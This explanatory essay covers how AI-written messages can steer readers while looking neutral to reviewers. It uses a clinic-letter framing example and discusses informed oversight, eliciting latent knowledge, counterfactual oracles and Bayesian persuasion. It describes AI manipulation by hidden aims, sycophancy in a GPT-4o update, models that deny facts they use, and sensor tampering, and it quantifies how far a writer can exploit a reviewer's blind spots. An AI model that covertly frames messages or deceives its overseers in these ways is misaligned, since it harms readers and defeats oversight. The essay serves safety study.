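# Messages written for effects on their readers that reviewers cannot see

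## The writer, the reader and the reviewer

When AI systems such as chatbots, drafting assistants and customer-service agents write for people, a person or a second AI system usually reviews whether the text is accurate, helpful, polite and safe. Developers use these judgments to train models and to decide which ones to release. But the reviewer is often not the person who will act on the message. A sentence can look neutral to a reviewer and still move a particular reader towards a particular decision, and the system that wrote it may be better able than the reviewer to predict this. Whether AI systems can choose wording for such effects, on instruction or as a by-product of training, is a question about both persuasion and oversight.

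The *writer* is the AI system that composes the message. The *reader* is the person whose beliefs or actions the message may change. The *reviewer* is a third party, human or model, who judges the text without being its intended reader. That judgment is the *rating*. The writer may have the reader's earlier messages, a file about them, its operator's instructions, and what it learned in training about how people respond to words. The reader knows their own circumstances and fears but seldom knows why the message is worded as it is. The reviewer has the text and sometimes the request that prompted it. A system "knows" something here if it has the information and the information can change what it writes. This doesn't imply experience or understanding. Theorists call the task of rating an action without knowing what the agent knows about it *informed oversight*.

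### The clinic letter

Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to write to its patients, and one patient has to decide whether to have an operation. Of every 100 people who have it, 90 survive and 10 die. The writer has room for one short sentence on the risk. It could write "90 in 100 people survive this operation" or "10 in 100 people die from this operation". Both are accurate, and a reader can work out either one from the other. The writer's input includes three earlier messages in the patient's file about a fear of surgery.

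The numbers come from a standard example in medical ethics. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) cites some evidence that patients choose an operation more often when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. This is *framing*, which means presenting the same facts in a way that makes one conclusion easier to reach.

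A reviewer, such as a nurse with a checklist, would approve either letter because the figure is right, the tone is kind, and there is a number to call with questions. If anything should trouble the nurse, it is the choice between the two sentences, but the nurse sees only one of them.

A nurse who notices that the message leaves out the death figure still learns little about why it was written that way. A considerate doctor might choose the survival figure to spare a frightened patient distress. A clinic might choose it to fill empty operating slots, and a model with no aim might produce it because the phrase was common in its training text. An insurer hoping to avoid the bill would prefer the death figure, which is just as true and could well lead this patient to decline the operation. Giving both figures helps, but the order in which they appear may still influence the patient.

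Hospitals already use AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counts 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of language models that draft replies to patients. Some were live pilots, mostly inside the hospital-records system Epic, and clinicians almost always had to edit the drafts before sending them. Editing does not reliably catch even plain mistakes. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors; PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the design. According to the summary by epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. This was a small simulation, but the faulty drafts contained errors that a reviewer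 could catch, and the clinic letter contains none. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a study of AI-drafted patient letters, warns that supervised drafting assumes experts will spot every critical error, although people tend to over-trust a machine's output, especially under the pressure of real work.

### How ratings approve and train models

A language model could answer any request in many different ways, and training on ratings changes which answers it tends to produce. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the developer gives the model a request, rates its responses, and adjusts the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Repeating this over many requests is called *reinforcement learning*. People cannot rate every response, so developers usually collect a limited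 set of human comparisons ("this answer is better than that one") and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores the remaining responses (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

The rater can also be an AI from the start, called an *LLM judge*. The reason is largely cost. Lambert puts a single human preference at a dollar or more and an AI one at under a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says human ratings are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI ratings are consistent but repeat the same biases. A judge often works from a rubric, a checklist written by a person or a model for the particular request. A rubric for the clinic letter might ask for the correct risk, plain language and an offer to answer questions. Both letters would get full marks, so this part of training would not push the model towards either sentence.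 The choice would then depend on an instruction, a habit from the original training text, or a second source of reward.

Developers also use ratings to approve a finished model. They run standard tests, have experts try the model by hand, and offer it to a small share of users to see whether they like it. In April 2025 these checks did not stop an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The standard tests looked good and the trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test and trial results, released the update, and began to withdraw it three days later. The case differs from the clinic letter because the users who gave a thumbs-up were readers, not third parties. Still, the update received favourable ratings despite behaviour that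 OpenAI's own rules discouraged.

### Advice, persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines *persuasion* as any influence that aims to change a person's belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion does this openly, with facts, reasons and evidence that the person can weigh. *Manipulation* bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. Honest advice is rational persuasion in which the adviser also chooses words to help the reader decide well by the reader's own standards. It can include a recommendation.

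A rough test for telling advice from manipulation is whether the words would still work if the adviser explained why they were chosen. The philosopher Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes manipulation as influence that succeeds only because its target does not know how it works. If the clinic added the line "We gave you the survival figure because you are frightened and the other figure might have put you off", some patients would be grateful, but others would want to start the decision again.

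Checking a message for false statements is a poor way to tell whether it is manipulative. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about recent crashes, all of them real. They treat deception, which aims at a false belief, as a special kind of manipulation. In the clinic example, the patient ends up with a true belief about the risk after reading either letter.

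Two recent works focus on hidden aims. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) separates a system's stated intent, such as informing, from a hidden one, such as selling, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. On these definitions, the insurer's letter is manipulation and the considerate doctor's probably is not, even though a reviewer could not fault the wording of either. The definitions do not fit nagging and guilt trips well, which are quite open, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but which most people would still call manipulative. This gap matters little here, because a reviewer can see nagging.

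Defenders of deliberate framing reply that a doctor has to put the risk in some form, and any form will push the patient toward some choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that passengers in a crowded subway car are bound to bump into each other, but this does not excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, the fact that a doctor cannot avoid influencing a patient does not justify choosing a frame for its effect. This reply seems right, though it leaves open which choices of frame resemble the shove.

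### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four features that could be used to define manipulation by AI systems and find difficulties with each, but they offer no single definition.

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour when that behaviour raises its score in training. One way to find incentives is to draw a diagram of the training set-up, with arrows from the system's actions to the things they affect and on to the score. If a path from action to score passes through a person's beliefs or behaviour, the system has an incentive to influence them. Suppose that the clinic rewards its model for booked operations. The path then runs from letter to patient to booking to score. If only the nurse's rating counts, the path runs through the nurse but not the patient. Training may then teach the model to win the nurse over, honestly or dishonestly, but the score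 does not reward steering the patient. Incentives do not fully determine what a system does. A model may never discover the rewarded behaviour, and it can also copy manipulation from novels and web pages without being rewarded for it.

*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation, because someone who knows about an influence and assents to it has simply been persuaded. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats it more cautiously, as a useful but sometimes misleading proxy. Covertness is hard to measure because people can be wrong about what a system is doing, and asking them whether it influenced them invites a yes. In the clinic letter, the figure is visible and only the reason for it is hidden. Covertness towards the reader can also differ from covertness towards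 the reviewer. For example, a patient who knows she dreads surgery might notice a slant that the nurse misses.

The natural test for *harm* is whether the person would have been better off without the action. This comparison is difficult because people change their minds anyway, often for the better, and someone has to decide which changes count as damage. If the operation is the patient's best chance, the survival letter may both help her and bypass her judgment. Akbulut and colleagues handle this by separating harm in the process, which manipulation always involves on their account, from harm in the outcome, which depends on whether the manipulation works and whether the result is bad for the person. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act uses an outcome test, banning manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

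The remaining feature is *intent*. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They state that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind. The definition is meant to separate a systematic pattern from an accident.

### What "intended" can mean for a trained system

The clinic's model could have learned to raise bookings without anyone telling it to. Its developer might have sent out thousands of letters, scored each by whether the patient booked, and trained the model on the scores. If survival wording got more bookings from frightened patients, the model would have learned to use it with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar algorithm, which tries out versions of a website and keeps those that increase some target behaviour, and describes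 four possible responses. One can drop intent from the definition of manipulation, keep it and deny that the algorithm manipulates anyone, or accept that the algorithm manipulates in a looser sense. One can also hold that manipulation consists in a lack of care about how the influence works, on the part of the algorithm or its designer. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), an evaluation of leading models, avoids the choice by treating manipulation as a property of outputs and making no claim about intentions.

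A less demanding notion of intent is enough for questions about wording. The *intended effect* of a message is the change in the reader that explains why the words were chosen, either because an instruction called for that change or because training favoured the words for producing it. One can test for it by asking what would have been written if the words had the opposite effect. This test borrows from Kenton and colleagues, who define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions influenced the world differently. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a procedure of this kind could help to measure intent.

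Suppose frightened patients had booked more often after reading the death figure. The model that learned from bookings would then have learned to write the death figure, so bookings are its intended effect. Another model learned only from the ratings of nurses, who gave slightly higher marks to the survival figure because it sounded warmer. That model would have kept the survival figure whatever the patients did, so any rise in bookings is a side effect. The two models can write identical letters for these different reasons, and a reviewer who has only one letter has no record of how the model came to write it.

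### How researchers measure an effect

A message may not have its intended effect. Finding out whether it changed anyone takes an experiment, because nobody can see how the same patient would have decided after a different letter. Comparing patients who received different letters is unreliable, especially if the writer chose who got which one. The writer might send the survival figure mainly to frightened patients, who refuse surgery more often anyway, and the letter would then appear to discourage surgery even though it had made patients more likely to accept it.

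Researchers avoid this problem with *random assignment*. They decide by chance who gets which message, so that fear, age and illness balance out between the groups on average. A *control group* receives a different message or none. Any remaining difference between the groups comes from the message or from chance, and chance matters less as the groups grow.

For decisions, the usual unit is the *percentage point*. If 600 of 1,000 patients choose surgery after one letter and 650 of 1,000 after the other (invented figures), the effect is 5 percentage points, from 60% to 65%. Someone who wanted it to sound larger could call it an 8% increase. For attitudes, researchers often divide by the *standard deviation*, a measure of how widely people's answers normally spread:

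effect = (average with the message − average in the control group) ÷ standard deviation

If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, a message that moves the average by 5 points has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person from the median to about the 58th percentile.

Akbulut and colleagues used this kind of design with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Participants rated their belief about a public policy, finance or health topic on a 0–100 scale, then either talked with a model for at least five turns or read static information cards, and then rated their belief again. The model had a covert goal in both conversation groups, with instructions to use manipulative tactics in one and not to deceive or invent facts in the other. Because people may not act on a stated belief,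 participants then faced two further choices, one a commitment in principle and one involving money. The control cards were also one-sided, so the comparison measures what the conversation added to slanted reading material, not the full effect of slanted information.

The team also counted how often the model used recognisable manipulative tactics, but the count did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. A reviewer who looks for such tactics is therefore measuring something other than the effect. The effect is also an average over many readers, so a survival figure that reassures frightened patients and makes suspicious ones warier could have almost no overall effect. Researchers would detect this only if they had recorded who was frightened and recruited enough patients to compare the groups.

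## Why a rating leaves out what the writer knows

A more capable reviewer would not necessarily solve the problem of the clinic letter. In discussing the problem of informed oversight in 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a reviewer who trains an AI system by rating its actions needs more than capability. The system may work out its answer using a fact that the reviewer does not think of and cannot easily find, even if the reviewer is the more capable of the two. The rating then takes no account of that fact.

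Christiano's first example was plagiarism. Suppose the reviewer asks for an original piece of writing and the system copies one from an obscure book. The system has the information that the piece is a copy, because it drew on the book. Even a reviewer who could write a better piece than the system would have to search a whole library to find out.

In 2019 Christiano restated the problem using the example of a system that defends a computer network. The owner gives it a high reward whenever there seems to have been no attack. Training favours any action that convinces the owner that the network is safe, and tampering with the alarm does this as effectively as stopping the attackers. The owner could record every bit that crosses the network and still miss the tampering, because recording the bits does not reveal what they do.

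Ratings therefore reward the right behaviour only if the reviewer has all the information the system has about how good its action is. The nurse in the clinic sees every word of the letter but has no forecast of how a patient with this file will respond to each of the two sentences. The model may have such a forecast, based on thousands of earlier letters.

### The condition in symbols

jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, gives a formal version. Call the writer A, the reviewer B and the text y. U(y) is what the text is really worth by the reviewer's own standards, and B(y) is the rating, which is also the writer's reward. Rewarding B(y) works only if B(y) is an *efficient* estimate of U(y) relative to A. This means, roughly, that A has no information from which it could predict the direction of the reviewer's error. Splitting the rating into two parts shows why this matters:

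B(y) = E[U(y) | what A knows] + e(y)

The first part is the value A expects the text to have, and e(y) is the error in the rating that A can foresee. If e(y) is zero for every text, the text with the highest rating is also the best one as far as A can tell. If e(y) varies, training rewards A for finding texts that the reviewer overrates. In the clinic, B gives both letters the same mark even though A expects them to have different results.

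jessicat compares the reviewer's position to that of someone faced with a *one-way function*, a calculation that is easy to do forwards and that nobody can practically undo. SHA-256, which turns any text into a string of 256 bits, is an example. Suppose B wants a string that did not come from feeding the function a short input beginning with 111. An honest A generates a string at random. A dishonest A picks an input beginning with 111, runs the function and hands over the result. Both strings look random, so B has to score them alike, however much smarter than A it is. In the analogy, the string is the letter and the hidden input is the reasoning that led to it.

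A comment on Arbital's copy of *Informed oversight* points out that if B wanted a string that did come from such an input, A could prove it by revealing the input. When B wants a string that did not, revealing an input can only prove a violation, and a writer who knows that input has no reason to reveal it. There is no similarly short proof that the writer complied. A considerate clinic has a similar difficulty, since it cannot easily prove that bookings did not influence its choice of sentence.

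The analogy makes the reviewer's task look harder than it is. Reversing SHA-256 is impractical, but a clinic with enough patients and time could learn what a sentence does by sending each patient one of the two versions at random.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves more generally that an evaluator's verdict cannot differ between two inputs that the evaluator cannot tell apart. The nurse must therefore give identical letters the same rating, even if they were written for different reasons. The nurse can tell the survival letter from the death letter and could rate them differently, but has no information that would justify it. Mahran also shows that an extra monitor sharpens an evaluation only if it separates cases that the existing monitors cannot tell apart. Five more nurses with the same checklist would add nothing here, though one with the patient's file might.

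### What a choice among equal ratings is worth

A small model with invented numbers illustrates roughly how much a writer could gain by choosing among texts that a reviewer rates equally.

Suppose the clinic's system drafts k letters for a patient and the nurse gives them all the same rating. The letters differ in how much they change the chance that such a patient will book the operation. These effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s percentage points. The writer has a forecast for each letter, and the forecasts have a correlation of r with the true effects: at r = 0 they are no better than guessing, and at r = 1 they rank the letters perfectly. The writer sends the letter with the highest forecast. Compared with a letter picked at random from the k drafts, the expected gain is

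gain = r × s × m(k)

where m(k) is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The highest of k forecasts is on average m(k) standard deviations above the mean forecast. Because forecasts contain errors, a letter whose forecast is one standard deviation above the mean has a true effect that is, on average, only r × s above the mean effect. The average gain from choosing the letter with the highest forecast is therefore m(k) × r × s. With 100 drafts, m(k) is about 2.5, so if s is 2 points and r is 0.5, the gain is about 2.5 points. If r is 0, there is no gain, however many drafts the writer produces.

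| Drafts (k) | m(k) | Gain at r = 0 | Gain at r = 0.2 | Gain at r = 0.5 | Gain at r = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 6.5 |

*Expected gain in percentage points when s = 2.*

A gain of 2.5 points could mean 625 bookings per 1,000 patients instead of 600, and no single letter would look unusual. The clinic would need about 6,000 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Doubling r doubles the gain, while going from 100 drafts to 1,000 adds only 0.7 points, so the quality of the forecasts matters more than the number of drafts. Experiments are needed to measure how well models forecast such effects. The formula applies whatever the writer's aim, so the gain is a benefit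 if the effect is how well the patient understands the risk.

The assumption of equal ratings is the only one a reviewer can change. A nurse who marks down pushy letters leaves the writer with less to choose from. If ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with effects, and the forecasts stay as good, the spread in effects among letters with the same rating falls to s × √(1 − 0.5²), or 87% of what it was. The gain then drops from 2.5 points to 2.2. At a correlation of 0.9, it drops to 1.1. A reviewer therefore has to judge effects very accurately to remove most of the gain.

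Other assumptions probably make the model overstate what the writer can achieve. A bell curve has no upper limit, but the effect of one sentence about a risk may have one. The drafts may also be near copies of one another, so choosing among 100 letters could be like choosing between two. Forecasts might reliably identify bad letters but fail to rank the good ones. If frightened and suspicious patients respond in opposite ways, average effects would also vary less between letters. Finally, the writer would choose by bookings only if instructed or trained to.

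### When a prediction does not reach the evaluator

Reviewers could try to get the forecast out of the system that made it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this problem using the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out actions whose footage looks good to them. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The people judging see only the footage, but the model must represent the tampering somehow in order to predict what the camera would show afterwards.

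Christiano and colleagues favour installing many independent sensors but do not want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all. They consider adding a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions. People would train it on simple cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope it also answers honestly in hard cases.

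Two different reporters would do well in this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the footage. They agree on every case that people can judge correctly. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator fits the training data better because it reproduces the mistakes.

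Suppose the clinic asks its model whether a letter will make the patient more likely to book. A direct translator would give the model's own forecast. A human simulator would give the nurse's opinion that the letter is clear, kind and unlikely to sway anyone. The choice of question also matters. Christiano and colleagues concentrate on objective facts about the outside world and avoid asking what the AI is "trying" to do. Following that approach, the clinic would ask how many patients like this one would book after each version, rather than why the model chose a particular sentence.

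In 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year. Researchers now have several partial methods. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work in which probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, recovered correct answers even when the model's output was wrong. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but, when asked, denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to expose such facts was to write the opening words of the model's answer and let it continue. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under many levels of oversight so that, once in use, it can apply what it has learned about how an ideal evaluator would judge.

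The gender experiment closely resembles the clinic letter, where the writer uses a patient's fear without mentioning it. But Cywiński and colleagues planted the secret themselves, so they could check whether an auditor had found it. Nobody has a known answer to check against when judging how a sentence will affect a particular patient, and establishing even the average effect takes a trial.

The model may also make no forecast when it writes. The model that learned from bookings, for example, may only have a habit of using the survival figure in letters to frightened patients. If so, a reviewer would learn more from the record of how the developer scored earlier letters than from questioning the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses a notion of knowledge broad enough to fit this case, since it covers the training process as well as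 the AI system.

### Rejecting what the reviewer does not understand

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, doubted that informed oversight was such an important problem. Dai asked why a reviewer who cannot follow the reasons for an action should not just give it a low rating. Christiano answered that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and a reviewer who rejects them gives up much of what a capable system could offer. The reviewer also has no clear set of understood actions to fall back on, since any action has some consequences that the reviewer understands and many that the reviewer does not. A nurse who rejected every letter with uncertain effects would have to reject them all, including one that gave both figures.

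Dai also suggested having the system explain its action. Christiano replied that a reviewer sometimes needs help to see why an action is bad, which might require a second system to argue against the first, and that it was unclear whether such debates would work. A system can also pick up complicated regularities from its training data that no hint would convey. Dai wondered whether giving the reviewer the same data would help. Christiano thought this made the problem less hopeless but saw no guarantee that the reviewer would learn as much from the data as the system had.

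Christiano had considered adding a measure of how informative the system's explanations are to its reward. Saunders objects in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that a good explanation would sometimes lower the rating of the action. A clinic model that explained its choice by the bookings it expected would get more reward for the explanation but less for the action. The comment on Arbital's page raises a different worry, that the system would start choosing actions because they give it a lot to explain.

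Christiano thought a reviewer could be fully informed without reverse-engineering the whole model, because the reviewer needs only the knowledge the model contains. For example, fitting a straight line to data is far easier than designing the line by hand, but the fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks. That is less certain for a large model trained on the bookings of thousands of patients.

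Dai's strongest objection, as it applies to messages, was that training should remove a hidden aim by itself, because a system that puts some of its effort into a secret goal should lose to a similar one that puts all of it into pleasing the reviewer. Another participant in the discussion replied that reinforcement learning does not reliably find the best-scoring system. Under the selection model, the objection also seems to face a more basic difficulty. When several drafts tie, choosing the one that sells operations does not lower the rating, so training on those ratings does not tend to remove the habit.

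A reviewer could break a tie by picking a draft at random, which would reduce the gain in the selection model to zero. jessicat considers a similar fix for the one-way function, in which the writer has to generate its string in a provably random way, but doubts that it works for very different problems. Random picking could fail with letters because the writer could submit ten drafts that all use the survival figure.

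Another proposal by Saunders, *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, uses a large penalty to make up for a low chance of detection. If a reviewer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of checking the book that was copied, a fine of more than 10,000 times the gain from copying would deter plagiarism. This works because a matching passage proves the offence, but a slanted letter contains no comparable proof to trigger the fine.

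Reviewers can also err by trusting too much. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) analyses a game in which an AI privately knows the quality of the action it proposes, and a human decides whether to oversee it. In some cases the AI knows that the action is harmful and a shutdown would help, but the human relies on her prior expectations and does not step in. The game treats the two as a team, so the avoidable harm does not depend on a hostile AI. Tong attributes it to the lack of a credible way to communicate that oversight is needed.

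### Removing the motive to influence readers

Some designs leave the reviewer uninformed and try to remove the system's reason to influence anyone. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose two such designs for an *oracle*, an AI system that can act only by answering questions. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, giving it the maximum reward.

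Their *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. With a small probability, the set-up hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens in the world, and has an automatic system score the answer against the outcome. The rest of the time the oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the answer, F is the true outcome, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if it does not. S is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that its expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected outcome. One such rule is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². The oracle therefore does best by reporting what it would expect to happen if nobody read the report, and it gains nothing by influencing the people who do.

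Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If the forecast was public, the profit became 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 when the public forecast was 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on public ones, because it was still predicting the profits companies would make if nobody saw the forecast. An oracle scored on public forecasts would do best to forecast 10.5 for the same company, because that forecast would come true (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

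Critics objected that this moves the difficulty into the automatic scorer, which has to withstand an arbitrarily intelligent system. The design also assumes that the oracle's goal covers only the current question. If its goal included the success of later copies of itself, it would again have a reason to influence its readers. A harmful answer could also turn up by chance while the oracle is still trying answers at random, although the reward would not favour it. One critic saw little difference between this design and training a model in isolation, then freezing it. A defender replied that the oracle can keep learning in use, and that it has no basis for behaving differently on the answers that count towards its reward because it cannot predict which ones they will be.

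A counterfactual oracle can make forecasts, but it cannot write the clinic's letters in quite the same way, because an unread letter has no effect to score. A developer could still apply the principle by training only on ratings of letters that never reach a patient, so that the patient's reaction cannot affect the score. The nurse would still have blind spots, and the clinic could still instruct the model to raise bookings.

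The *low-bandwidth oracle* chooses from a short list of answers that its owners consider safe, such as yes and no. People read these answers, so Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer does not change when the answer is given. They also warn against combining oracles carelessly. If only messages of up to 5 bits are certainly safe, two oracles that each supply half of a 10-bit answer could together deliver a dangerous message.

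Limits of this kind suit the danger Armstrong and O'Rourke had in mind, that a message could talk people into releasing the system. They do much less to prevent framing, because choosing between the survival figure and the death figure takes only one bit. In the selection model, one bit gives the writer about 22% of the gain from picking the best of 100 drafts, and 5 bits, enough to choose among 32 letters, give more than 80%.

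## How a truthful text can steer one audience and look neutral to another

A writer that may send each reader only one of two approved sentences can still steer people by choosing who gets which. This can work even on careful reasoners who know someone is trying to influence them. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how far such influence can go when every report is honest.

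### The prosecutor's investigation

Their main example has a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge updates her beliefs by the laws of probability and convicts if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows which investigation he chose and that he chose it to get convictions.

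With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does better with a test that errs in one direction, incriminating every guilty defendant and also 3 in 7 of the innocent ones. Out of 1,000 defendants, the test incriminates all 300 who are guilty and 300 of the 700 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then guilty with probability

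0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

This is just enough for a conviction, so the judge convicts all 600. She convicts 60% of all defendants even though she knows that 70% of them are innocent.

No investigation could lead a rational judge to convict more than 60% of defendants. Her belief in guilt must average out to her initial 30% across all cases, because evidence that sometimes raises it must at other times lower it. She convicts only when her belief is at least 50%, so if she convicts a share c of defendants, 0.5 × c cannot exceed 0.3, and c cannot exceed 0.6. The prosecutor reaches this limit with an investigation that leaves her certain of innocence whenever she acquits and only 50% sure of guilt whenever she convicts.

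The test does not make the judge's verdicts more accurate. She is right about the 300 guilty defendants and the 400 whom the test clears, or 700 in 1,000. She would have been right just as often if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence.

None of the reports is false, so someone who checked each one against its test result would approve them all. The steering comes from the rule for choosing what to say, which can't be seen in any single report. Suppose that 30% of the clinic's patients would benefit from an operation, and its screening test flags all of them and 3 in 7 of the others. The sentence "Your screening result suggests that surgery could help you" is true in every letter that contains it. The nurse can confirm it from the laboratory report, but would need the test's error rates, or a comparison of many letters, to see what the clinic is doing. A model that mentions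 borderline results only to patients who are likely to book also follows a rule that can't be seen in any one letter.

The example assumes that the prosecutor cannot hide or distort a result once he has it. Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that this is a strong assumption but give cases where it roughly holds, such as drug trials that a company must register before it starts. They also show that the outcome stays the same if the prosecutor may withhold results, as long as the judge can verify what he does report and knows which investigation he chose. A trained model resembles this prosecutor in that its training fixes how it responds to each kind of case, but patients, unlike the judge, don't know the model's rule. Researchers have begun to train language models in persuasion games of this sort.

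### A second listener

The judge can rely on the prosecutor's report, but a patient often cannot verify a sentence such as "this is a good option for you". Economists call such claims *cheap talk*: the speaker loses nothing by making them, and the listener cannot check them. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) examines how a second listener changes what a speaker can credibly tell the first.

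In their model, the speaker knows which of two states of the world is true, and each listener chooses an action based on her beliefs. Let v₁ be the speaker's gain from the first listener's action when she believes the truth in state 1 instead of the opposite, v₂ the same gain in state 2, and w₁ and w₂ the corresponding gains from the second listener's action. In private, the speaker can be credible to the first listener only if neither v₁ nor v₂ is negative, because otherwise he would lie in one of the states. In public, he needs only v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ to be non-negative.

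One of their examples is a firm that wants a good bond rating and low wage demands. It would like the rating agency to think its profits are high and the union to think they are low, whatever they really are. With some invented numbers, its gains from the truth could look like this:

| True profits | Gain if the agency believes the truth | Gain if the union believes the truth | Total in public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
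| High | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Low | −1 | +3 | +2 |

In private, the firm would claim high profits to the agency and low profits to the union in either case, so neither has any reason to listen. In public, each lie would hurt the firm more with one listener than it would help with the other, so both can believe what the firm says. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*. A second listener can also ruin communication that would have worked in private, which they call *subversion*. For instance, someone who writes a letter of recommendation may be less honest if the candidate will read it. Battaglini and Makarov tested such games in the laboratory in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* and found clear evidence that adding another audience changes communication between the sender and the first receiver.

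Sometimes a speaker does best by being vague. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with one promotion to give and two candidates who will each stay with the firm as long as they have a fair chance. If the boss reveals who will get it, the other candidate leaves, but a statement with no content keeps both.

A reviewer, as a second listener, can keep the writer honest only if what the writer gains from being believed depends on what is true. The firm meets this condition because it gains more from being thought profitable when it really is. A nurse who gives a recommendation the same rating whether or not it suits the patient adds a constant incentive to make one claim. If the incentive from bookings is also constant, the writer makes whichever claim is rewarded more, true or not. A nurse who favours cheerful letters could even make an otherwise frank model dishonest.

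The model also assumes that both listeners get the same information from a public statement. If a phrase affects the patient in a way the nurse does not notice, the nurse's presence does not constrain that part of the message.

### What words say and what they bring about

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three kinds of act. The first is saying something with a certain meaning. The second is what a speaker does in saying it, such as promising, warning or marrying. The third is what a speaker does by saying it, such as frightening, consoling or persuading somebody. Austin called acts of the third kind *perlocutionary* and described them in terms of "consequential effects upon the feelings, thoughts, or actions" of people, in a passage quoted in Saul's *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* (2018). In Saul's example,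 getting married is an act of the second kind, and making one's ex jealous is a perlocutionary act.

The clinic informs the patient by stating a survival rate, which may also calm her enough to book. The nurse can check the rate, but not whether it will calm the patient, because that effect comes later.

Saul uses Austin's idea to define a *covert perlocutionary act*, which fails if the audience recognises that the speaker intends the effect. Most deception works this way, and Saul thinks some *dogwhistles* do too. The Washington Post journalist Richard Morin applied that term in 1988 to a puzzle in opinion polling, where small changes in a question sometimes produced very different answers, as if respondents heard something in it that the researchers did not.

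Saul calls a dogwhistle *overt* when it is a coded message that its target audience understands. When George W. Bush spoke of "wonder-working power" in his 2003 State of the Union address, most listeners heard ordinary political rhetoric, but fundamentalist Christians recognized a phrase for the power of Christ. A *covert* dogwhistle works without even the target audience noticing. It leads people to apply an attitude they already hold to a question that the attitude would not otherwise have affected.

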